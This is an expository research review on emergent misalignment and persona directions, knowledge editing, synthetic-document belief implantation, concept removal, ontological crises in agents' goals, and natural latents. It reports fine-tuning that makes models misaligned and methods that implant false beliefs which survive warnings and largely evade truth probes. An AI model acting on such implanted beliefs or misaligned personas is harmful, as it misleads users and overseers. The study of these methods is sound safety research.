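Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, projects a chosen direction out of the activations while the model trains. Later layers never receive that component, so changing it cannot reduce the training loss, and the model has to learn the task without it. The method is intended to prevent an unwanted generalisation.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this operation to emergent misalignment. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two kinds of system prompt, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a small set of "persona" directions.

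Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Projecting out the persona directions during training reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The blocked model also failed to learn its narrow task, on which its score fell from 0.902 to zero. The drop is hard to interpret because the task was to give bad advice, and the score came from the same ratings of alignment. Anything that improves the model's answers on all topics would also lower the score. As Nadaf acknowledges, the block may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all, rather than just the unwanted generalisation.

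The timing of the projection matters. It removed only 36% of the misalignment when applied to a model that was already misaligned. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions during training had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), perhaps because the model could already produce these directions and training only had to change what triggered them.

Pushing a model away from a direction during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this raised a smaller model's misalignment from 24% to 51%, with one training run per condition. They suggest that training compensates for the push. If the task favours 2 units of the concept and steering subtracts 3, the model can learn to supply 5. Projection does not reward this compensation, because the result is zero however much the model supplies.

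### Editing a stored fact

Weight editing is meant to last. Editors such as ROME and MEMIT treat a weight matrix *W* in the middle of a network as a lookup table. The activation for a subject acts as a key *k*, and the output *Wk* leads to the answer. To change the answer, the editor finds an output *y* that produces the new one and looks for a change Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *y*. The smallest is

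Δ = (*y* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*).

For any other key *q*, the output changes by

(*y* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*).

If *k* = (1, 0) and *q* = (0.8, 0.6), the second key receives 80% of the change, whether or not the two facts are related. A fact that follows from the edited one but has a perpendicular key receives none of it. Practical editing methods try to limit the damage. AlphaEdit, for instance, allows only changes that preserve the outputs for a collection of other keys.

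*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further updates that an edit implies. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The model's answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should then change too, because Prince founded the label, but its answer about the name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

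Editors are unreliable in both respects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on the language model GPT-J. On average, they changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Disturbance was more common when the keys were close together, as the formula predicts.

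A good editing method can still miss a whole class of implications. Over 100 edits reported in *SUIT* (2025), models edited with AlphaEdit always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the subject, but never when it identified the subject through a different fact, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Two other editing methods also scored zero on such questions, probably because the description does not produce the edited key at the edited layer.

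Training on many documents spreads a change further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers had a language model write articles, textbooks and other documents set in a world where this was true, then trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Llama then used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the false belief also influenced its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. For most kinds of fact, models trained this way kept the belief even when told in a prompt that their training had included something false.

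AlphaEdit did poorly throughout these tests. However, it had to implant each detailed story as a series of single-sentence edits, and it may not be suited to that task. Document training had limits too. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues also fitted new probes, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. However, they may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents, which differs from that of ordinary text. The model does not necessarily represent a statement as false when such a probe detects it.

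### Removing a concept from the weights

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the equivalent in a neural network as a component of the weights that should respond only to one concept and reproduce the network's internal states for that concept. Subtracting the component should remove the concept, and adding it to a network that lacks the concept should introduce it.

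For each layer, let the columns of *X*⁺ be the layer's inputs for examples of the concept, and those of *X*⁻ its inputs for everything else. With Σ⁺ = *X*⁺*X*⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = *X*⁻*X*⁻ᵀ, the component is

*W*⁺ = *W*Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†,

where † marks the pseudo-inverse. To remove the concept, the researcher replaces *W* with *W* − *αW*⁺.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs. The squared activity of the first sums to 9 over examples of the concept and 1 over everything else, while that of the second sums to 1 and 9. Then *W*⁺ contains 90% of each weight from the first input and 10% of each weight from the second, so subtracting it with *α* = 1 leaves 10% and 90%. The method therefore works best when little else uses the concept's inputs, and it weakens anything else that does.

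Removal worked well in image classifiers. After Kwon and colleagues removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned *α*, its accuracy closely matched that of a network retrained without the class, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1. They also removed a set of made-up facts from Llama-3.2-1B. The model's score for reproducing them exactly fell to 0.028, compared with at least 0.095 for the established methods, and the model kept about 93% of its general usefulness. Slower methods that train in many steps still did better overall, especially on privacy.

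The evidence that the component can give a network a new concept is weaker. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, adding the component for glasses and subtracting the one for a goatee changed the faces accordingly. But the network had already learned about glasses, and the component came from its own weights, so this only shows that the component can strengthen a concept the network already has.

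Traces of a concept can remain inside a network after the concept has disappeared from its behaviour. On CIFAR-10, the value of *α* that best matched the retrained network's accuracy left more of the removed class in the edited network's activations than there was in the retrained network's (0.611 versus 0.410 on the measure used). The retrained network's score is a better target than zero, because even a network that never learned a class can partly distinguish its images. The same standard applies to tests that use new probes or brief retraining, where a removed concept should be about as hard to recover as it would be in a network that never had it.

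Nadaf found a clearer failure after trying to erase the persona directions from a model's weights. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Adding the original directions to the activations also shifted the model towards misaligned answers at the same strength as before the edit, but this proves little by itself because adding them bypasses the edited weights.

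### Changing a belief or changing the category

The false baking temperature changes a belief about cakes but not the category, since the same things still count as cakes. Changing the category would change which things count, as when the diamond maximizer has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. An edit can also move a single member from one category to another. This changes a belief about that member, but the model should then also attribute many new properties to it.

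In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 edits of this last kind to Llama-2 7B. If a cobra becomes a dog, for example, it should bark. Nineteen people answered the same kind of multiple-choice questions after being asked to imagine the change. Random guessing would score about 25% on questions about properties.

| Method | Gives the new category | Gives properties that should change | Gives properties that should stay |
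|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| Weight editing (ROME) | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Statement in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

The model usually gave the new label, but fewer than half of the properties that should have changed did. After fine-tuning, the label changed almost every time, but the model's answers about the properties were no better than guesses.

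Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tried to change categories by giving each of 452 concepts the definition of another. If an edit defines a publisher as a very tall building, for example, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher. In the three larger models they tested, the editing methods scored about 88–100% on reproducing the new definitions, yet at most 36% of the members left their category. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B scored 100% on the definitions, but no members left their category. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found the same gap between definitions and membership with ROME, and a series of such edits damaged general abilities faster than edits to ordinary facts.

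A model may store "Victoria University Press is a publisher" separately from any definition, so these failures don't prove that a category's boundary can't be moved. They also come from older models and from methods that predate training on large sets of synthetic documents. The successful experiments show that training on such documents can change a model's beliefs about a category, and that removing a component can suppress a whole category, but neither result shows that a boundary moved.

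To test whether a concept's boundary has moved, researchers could train a model on documents that consistently use a word in its new sense, then give it borderline cases described without the word. If the boundary had moved, the model would classify the cases by the new boundary and act accordingly, and a probe fitted to the old boundary would misclassify the cases whose category had changed.

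## Restating a goal when the ontology changes

An agent that replaces its ontology still has a utility function defined over the old ontology's states. It cannot rank the new ontology's states until that function is translated. In 2011 de Blanc proposed a procedure for translating it. Programmers write one ontology by hand and assign a utility to each of its states. The procedure then carries those utilities over to every other ontology the agent might come to believe, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. The simplest case has one old ontology and one new one.

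### De Blanc's procedure

The procedure works on finite state models, which have a fixed number of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on that symbol and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model consists of one transition matrix *T*(*x*) for each motor symbol *x*, and one sensor matrix *A*. Each column of *T*(*x*) gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state, and each column of *A* gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in one state.

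The next step is to find a map *φ* from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it may send a new state to several old states with different probabilities. With such a map in hand, the new utility of a state *s* is the average of the old utilities,

*U*′(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*r*, *s*) *U*(*r*),

where the sum runs over the old states *r* and *φ*(*r*, *s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to *r*.

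De Blanc sets three requirements for *φ*. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in those names, *φ* should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, *φ* should come close to doing this. The third requirement matters most in practice, because two good models of the same world should resemble each other.

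To make "nearly" precise, the procedure adds a second map *ψ* from old states to new ones and asks each model to imitate the other, an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict a move in the new model by way of the old one, translate the current state with *φ*, apply the old transition, and translate the result back with *ψ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far such a prediction *q* is from the model's own distribution *p*:

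*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

For two matrices, *D* is the sum over their columns. The procedure chooses *φ* and *ψ* together to minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁(*x*) ‖ *ψT*₀(*x*)*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀(*x*) ‖ *φT*₁(*x*)*ψ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*ψ*),

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The printed paper has a slip here. Its sensor terms compare *A*₁ with *ψA*₀*φ* and *A*₀ with *φA*₁*ψ*, but those matrices generally have the wrong dimensions to multiply. The paper's own text describes the comparison correctly, as *A*₀*φ* with *A*₁ and *A*₁*ψ* with *A*₀.

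### A corridor with a fifth place

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five places.

Ten runs of a hill-climbing search, which starts from a random map and repeatedly makes small improvements, found several local optima. The table shows the best map and the utilities derived from it for the original goal and, as a harder test, for the goal of standing on the old third place.

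| New place | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly because the ends look and behave the same in both models, but the harder goal does not. In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those are different places. The map gives full utility to the fourth place and about half to the third, so an agent standing on the third place would walk away from it. If the programmers had meant "two steps from the left end", the translation has changed their goal, and the procedure gives them no warning.

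De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly returns the original state. This is a fair description when starting from the old model, whose two middle places return to themselves about 85% of the time. (The printed matrix gives a probability of 0.137 for going from the old third place to the first, but multiplying the two maps gives 0.001, and the printed figure would make the column add up to 1.136 instead of 1.) It is less accurate for the new model's middle place, which returns to itself only 28% of the time and goes to each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

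Predictions from that place are correspondingly poor. If the agent moves right from the new third place, it always arrives at the fourth, but predicting the move through the old model gives the fourth place a probability of 0.36 and the right end 0.50. The divergence is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. No map can bring every such term to zero, because a model with four places cannot fully reproduce one with five.

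### How far the procedure goes

The corridor is about as large a problem as the search can comfortably handle. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents that acquire new sensors.

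Local optima are a worse problem here than in ordinary engineering, because a search that stops at a poor optimum gives the agent a different goal as well as a less accurate answer. Reversing the corridor from left to right leaves the problem the same, but the published *ψ* is not its own mirror image, so even the best published run seems not to have finished.

The objective also gives every state equal weight, including states the agent will never visit. It cannot distinguish states that behave alike, because the first requirement is that names are irrelevant. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which. Swapping the two states leaves every transition and sensor reading the same, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that does not. An agent that wanted a diamond in the box could end up wanting glass.

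In a 2011 forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was too early to propose any specific algorithm because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. The second concern seems minor because each term has a natural order, with the model's own matrix as the truth and the imitation as the guess, and the objective includes both directions of imitation.

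The agent may not need to search for a map, because evidence for a new theory often provides one. Special relativity, for example, replaced the old rule for combining velocities and also showed how the old quantities relate to the new ones. This helps an agent that reasons its way to a new theory, but it helps much less with a network whose categories shift during training, because gradient descent doesn't show how the new categories relate to the old ones.

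A more serious objection is that the composition itself can distort the utility function. Suppose the old world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of a position is its number. The new world has positions 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If each new position maps to the old one that contains it, then positions 90 to 99 all have utility 9, and the agent has no reason to move from 90 to 99. The new utility rises in steps where a smooth slope would seem natural. Signal engineers call this kind of distortion aliasing.

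Because *φ* is stochastic, it can blend neighbouring values, and in the corridor it does. If the four old places have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which is almost a smooth slope. However, blending depends on what the search finds, and the objective does not reward smooth utilities. An average also cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so if the new ontology contains something far better than anything in the old one, the translated function assigns it no more utility than the best old state.

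One could instead choose the most plausible utility function whose average over each group of new states equals the old value. On the line, *x*/10 − 0.45 meets this condition. For example, its average over positions 40 to 49 is the old value, 4. Judging plausibility requires a prior over utility functions, which might favour smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. Such a prior already contains value judgements. If a robot avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another, only the prior can determine whether it should be as cautious with the new one.

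### Sorting the problem by what has changed

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the problem is several problems of differing difficulty that need different tools. Some changes alter the level of detail. In the easiest of these, a bridge law connects a term in the old theory to one in the new, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. It is harder when one old category corresponds to many new ones. Pain, for instance, may involve different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee, and an agent that cares about pain should recognise both. In the hardest cases, the two theories explain the same observations with concepts that have no logical relation. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in placing the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's here, because "mass" has a different meaning in each theory.

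Other changes alter the context but not the level of detail. An agent that promotes economic growth in a city might learn astrophysics and conclude that driving someone to work has no measurable effect on the universe. It should ignore this larger context. But a program that judges text by its letters alone should consider punctuation once it learns about it, because a comma can reverse the meaning of a sentence. People also change social concepts. A medical system that defines a human being by biology, for example, may harm a patient with artificial limbs and a chip in the brain.

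For changes of context, Pärnpuu suggests comparing how well the agent achieves its goal under the old model and the new one, then keeping the model under which it does better. This works only if the measure of success remains valid after the change, and Pärnpuu concedes that an invalid measure may still produce numbers.

The division helps show where de Blanc's procedure applies. It handles one old category with many physical forms well, because *φ* can map any number of new states to the same old one. When the theories are incommensurable, it still returns the best-scoring map, and a bad score is the only sign that something is wrong. It cannot represent a change in what people mean by "person" when the physical world has stayed the same.

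Some goals should not survive a change of ontology. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval machine built to eradicate disease by killing witches. No bridge law connects witches to bacteria, so the machine would have to go back to the purpose behind its instructions.

### Avoiding the translation

An agent's goal needs no translation if it refers only to something that never changes. Percepts are an obvious choice, because the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the signal, as in the webcam example. The possible percepts can also change if the sensors change.

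The other way to avoid translation is to leave the utility function attached to the first ontology. The crude version produces the diamond maximizer that treats quantum physics as an illusion. A more sensible version uses the old ontology for values and the new one for predictions. Wei Dai (2012) says in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people do roughly this. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate things, and use physics only where it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai considers this clever but doubts that it would work in a future with many copies of the same person, or with group minds that have no clear boundaries. In such a world the old categories would not be enough to answer even everyday questions.

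### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for goals whose objects turn out to have parts. If X consists of Y, an agent that valued X should value Y in the same way. The article describes a species that values warmth in the world, not just the feeling of it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone who pictures moving particles feels no warmth and may conclude that the universe contains nothing worth having.

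The physics establishes only what heat consists of, so it does not support that conclusion. The claim that heat is worth wanting only if it is irreducible is a separate value judgement, and one can reject it. Under the rule, the species should therefore value the motion of the particles, and a warm summer remains better than a cold winter.

Arbital acknowledges that this argument is limited, because consistency alone doesn't determine which values a confused person should adopt. A species that has stopped caring about warmth has consistent values, and so does one that values the motion of particles. The case for the rule rests on an intuition that confused people are likely to share, that it would be bad to end up with a utility of zero everywhere. A machine with a definite utility function may lack this intuition, so its designers would have to build the rule in.

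The default is also hard to apply in some cases. If the species had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth, it would have to decide whether both kinds keep their value. Or suppose someone believed heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid explicitly. The nearest real thing to caloric might be electricity, but it would be absurd to value electricity for that reason. It would be better to go back to the original feeling about warmth and attach that to the true theory. De Blanc's procedure cannot do this, because it receives only a list of utilities, without the reasons for them.

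How far back to go is an open question. Infants do not believe that all thinking beings should have rights. People arrived at such principles partly through beliefs that Arbital describes as factual mistakes. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal helped to inspire opposition to slavery. A procedure that discarded every conclusion people reached partly through false beliefs might lose these principles, while keeping every explicit moral theory would preserve many that are incoherent or cruel.

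### When a concept comes apart

The goal of standing on the third place failed because two descriptions that had always agreed came apart. Some alignment researchers call this splintering, and call the task of carrying a concept across the break concept extrapolation. Let *q* send each new situation that the old model could describe to its old counterpart. A reward *R*′ in the new model extends the old reward *R* if

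*R*′(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

wherever *q* applies. Where *q* does not apply, the equation allows anything. The reward splinters if there is no single natural extension. A goal about momentum may survive a change of physics without trouble. A goal about honour may not, because people now distinguish several ideas that the word once covered.

Under the proposal, an agent should notice when its reward splinters, then act cautiously or ask for guidance before extending the concept. It needs to handle only the splintering it actually encounters, so nobody has to define the goal for every possible universe. AIXI, by contrast, would move from classical to quantum physics without noticing anything unusual, because it uses evidence only to reweight its hypotheses.

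The danger of not noticing is the main point of a typology by Stuart Armstrong, which Pärnpuu reproduces:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Scrambled utility, which the agent cannot influence | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| Scrambled utility, which the agent can influence | People may detect the change | Very high |
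| Much noise in the utility | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Some noise in the utility | Small chance that it is not so bad | High |

These rankings are informal judgements with no experiment behind them. They do agree with the corridor, where the altered goal looks perfectly orderly.

Armstrong has also suggested that an ontological crisis may be the same problem as bad behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, since in both cases the agent loses regularities it relied on. But the two can occur separately. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will probably misjudge a white cat, even though its categories and weights have not changed since training. Monitoring the inputs can detect cases like the white cat, but detecting a splintered concept requires watching how the learner revises its own model.

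Concept extrapolation still describes the task more than it provides a method. Its definition depends on which extensions count as "natural", but gives no way to recognise one. No measure of uncertainty is likely to detect every break. Asking people helps when they have a definite preference that they never stated, but not when their own concept has splintered too.

### Utility without complete worlds

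Translation looks necessary partly because of the usual view of utility functions. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes this view, in which a utility function takes a complete physical description of a world and returns a number. If the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. A new physical theory then changes the inputs, and the detector no longer works.

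Demski prefers a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the room is warm", and requires no complete worlds. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The main constraint is that the utility of an event equals the weighted average over the ways it could happen. For an event *A* and any further question *B*,

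*U*(*A*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *U*(*A* and *B*) + *P*(not *B* | *A*) *U*(*A* and not *B*).

An agent can thus go on valuing warm rooms while its beliefs about particles change. It still has to decide what to do when a concept splits in two. Suppose "this is hot" has utility 10, and the agent then learns to distinguish hot fires (nine cases in ten) from hot peppers (one in ten). Assigning 10 to both satisfies the constraint, and so does assigning 11 to fires and 1 to peppers, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. The framework rules out some translations but does not determine which of these two to use.

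In a review published with the post, the reviewer agrees that ontology is a real problem but has a related complaint, that Demski only hints at a solution and specifies neither the language of the events nor how observations should change their utilities. The reviewer also argues that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can handle changes of ontology without giving up utility functions. The drawback of that theory is a "monotonicity principle" that bars an agent from preferring that some computation not run.

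### Whether a correct translation exists

All these proposals assume that there is a correct way to restate a goal in a new ontology. Dai questions this with the example of a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its world-model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the function receives the wrong kind of input and the robot crashes. Dai suspects that people are in a similar position, because everyday thinking treats pain as a label attached to a person and physics contains no such label.

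Losing faith in God is a common example of a human ontological crisis, and LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* also uses it. Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because a world of oneself, other people and matter is much the same with or without gods. A commenter on the post replies that someone who derives every duty from God's will has no duties left without it. That would be a severe crisis, but believers often break commandments they accept, which suggests that few people's motives are that simple.

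Dai's deeper worry is that there may be no principled way to translate human values into a new ontology, because evolution assembled human world-models from a jumble of rules of thumb. Many people would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary. If no principled translation exists, despair might be a reasonable response, and Arbital's assurance that warmth survives would not extend to everything people value.

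Other replies under Dai's post point out that finding some translation is easy. The brain already turns physical states into an everyday picture of the world and then judges that picture, so combining the two steps gives a judgement of physical states. This is de Blanc's composition again, with human perception as the map. It would repeat the mistakes of perception, so it would rate people who only appear happy as highly as people who are happy. Another commenter distinguishes things that are real but not fundamental, such as heat, from things that are not real at all, such as gods. An agent with a sufficiently detailed physics should be able to locate the first kind. The second kind has no referent under any translation, so the agent has to revise the goal.

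According to another reply, the problem is underdetermined. The robot must still collect coins in the house it was built for, but many utility functions over particles would make it do that, and they differ in cases that never arise there. For human values, such cases already exist. People who agree that pain is bad disagree about when a fetus begins to feel it and which animals do. Uploaded minds would raise further questions, such as how to count the votes of a person with a thousand copies. As with carbon-14 and the diamond maximizer, the facts alone do not determine where to draw the boundary.

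## When concepts can be translated between two ontologies

A concept in an old ontology may have no counterpart in a new one, even if the two ontologies agree about everything anyone can observe. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in a 1975 paper that two theories can imply the same observations and still posit different things to explain them. An AI system could therefore predict the world as well as its designers do without sharing their concepts.

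In practice, concepts translate between minds more easily than this suggests. Babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the things the word could refer to before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this contrast and ask which concepts are certain to be translatable.

### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity which may differ between them. A latent variable Λ can have two useful properties.

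*Mediation* means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The latent then explains everything the two parts have in common. The unknown bias of a die, for instance, mediates between its rolls.

*Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to determine the latent:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch reveals it. A natural latent has both properties.

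The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be a redundant variable, so that Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Let *p* be the probability that Λ′ has some value *a* given Λ. Given Λ, the events *f*₁(*X*₁) = *a* and *f*₂(*X*₂) = *a* are independent and each has probability *p*, so both occur with probability *p*². But they are the same event, so *p* = *p*². Therefore *p* is 0 or 1 for every value *a*, which means Λ determines Λ′.

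Now suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator. By the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's. A goal stated in terms of Alice's concept needs a translation in this direction, from Bob's latent to Alice's, just as de Blanc's map goes from new states to old ones. Bob's latent may also contain information that Alice's lacks. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the agents have the same concept under two names.

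Conversely, natural latents are the only latents whose translation is guaranteed. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are trivially independent once *X*₁ is known, and *X*₂ would work equally well. A guarantee must hold for every latent Bob might choose, including these two, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Other concepts may translate into a particular ontology, but Alice cannot count on it.

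### Temperature and a biased coin

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant across chunks. Once the temperature is known, the microscopic details of chunks that are far enough apart are also nearly independent. Any theory that accounts for what the chunks have in common must therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature. This supports Arbital's view that a species valuing warmth can keep its goal after it discovers moving particles.

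Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the error for a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same median.

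A fair toss has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 1 bit. Given the second batch, the first median has an average entropy of only 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the median is close to a toss-up. The theorem bounds the error in the translation by

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

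The median is redundant but not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. Two batches of flips from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time are more alike than "mostly heads" can explain.

Many sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Suppose two sensors each report a hidden bit correctly 90% of the time, and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bit mediates between the readings, but one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound is 0.94 bits, nearly as much as the 1 bit of uncertainty before any reading. If hundreds of such sensors were split into two large groups, each group would leave almost no uncertainty about the bit. Whether a concept counts as natural can therefore depend on how one divides the observations.

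### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, although they may disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could use this to make concepts last. If an old theory was right about two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts should carry over to any later theory that explains how the parts interact. But new evidence often changes the predictions. In de Blanc's corridor, discovering a fifth place changes when the agent expects to see the right end, so the theorem does not establish whether "the third place" survives.

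The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Two language models that read the same tokens share an obvious division, but a person and a machine with different sensors may not. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) aims to relax a related requirement. It treats world-models as transducers, machines that turn a stream of inputs into outputs, and looks for convergence when their interfaces differ slightly, as they might after training on slightly different data.

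The theorem also doesn't address how hard it is to extract the information a latent contains. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, his latent would still determine Alice's, but she might never find the function that recovers the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only "translatability in principle" and add that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

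Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats translating concepts as a trade-off between communication and computation. To convey a concept, one agent sends a small seed, and the other expands it into a full concept using its own experience. A shorter message leaves more for the receiver to compute. English and Chinese speakers can align their words for "horse" with one line of a dictionary because both already have the concept, but explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes a long description. Hu measures the length of a message by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute this quantity in general, so researchers can only use upper bounds.

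### Whether networks converge in practice

If many human concepts are natural latents, different learners should tend to arrive at them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

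Their main evidence used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the caption. The score for pair *i* is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common,

*s*ᵢ = (number of shared neighbours) / *k*, with *k* = 10.

Stronger language models had higher average scores. Random lists would give about 0.01.

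Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test detects only coarse similarity. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so both models pick the same ones as a given car's neighbours. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

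The drop in score was specific to comparisons between images and text. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores of 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections. Small errors that could make close neighbours hard to match in any representation therefore don't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, the score for images and text stayed stable. The models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

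On ImageNet, lengthening captions beyond around 100–250 words did not improve agreement between vision and language models. On a measure that compares all the distances between items, this agreement reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

#### Does the trend continue?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the recent models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

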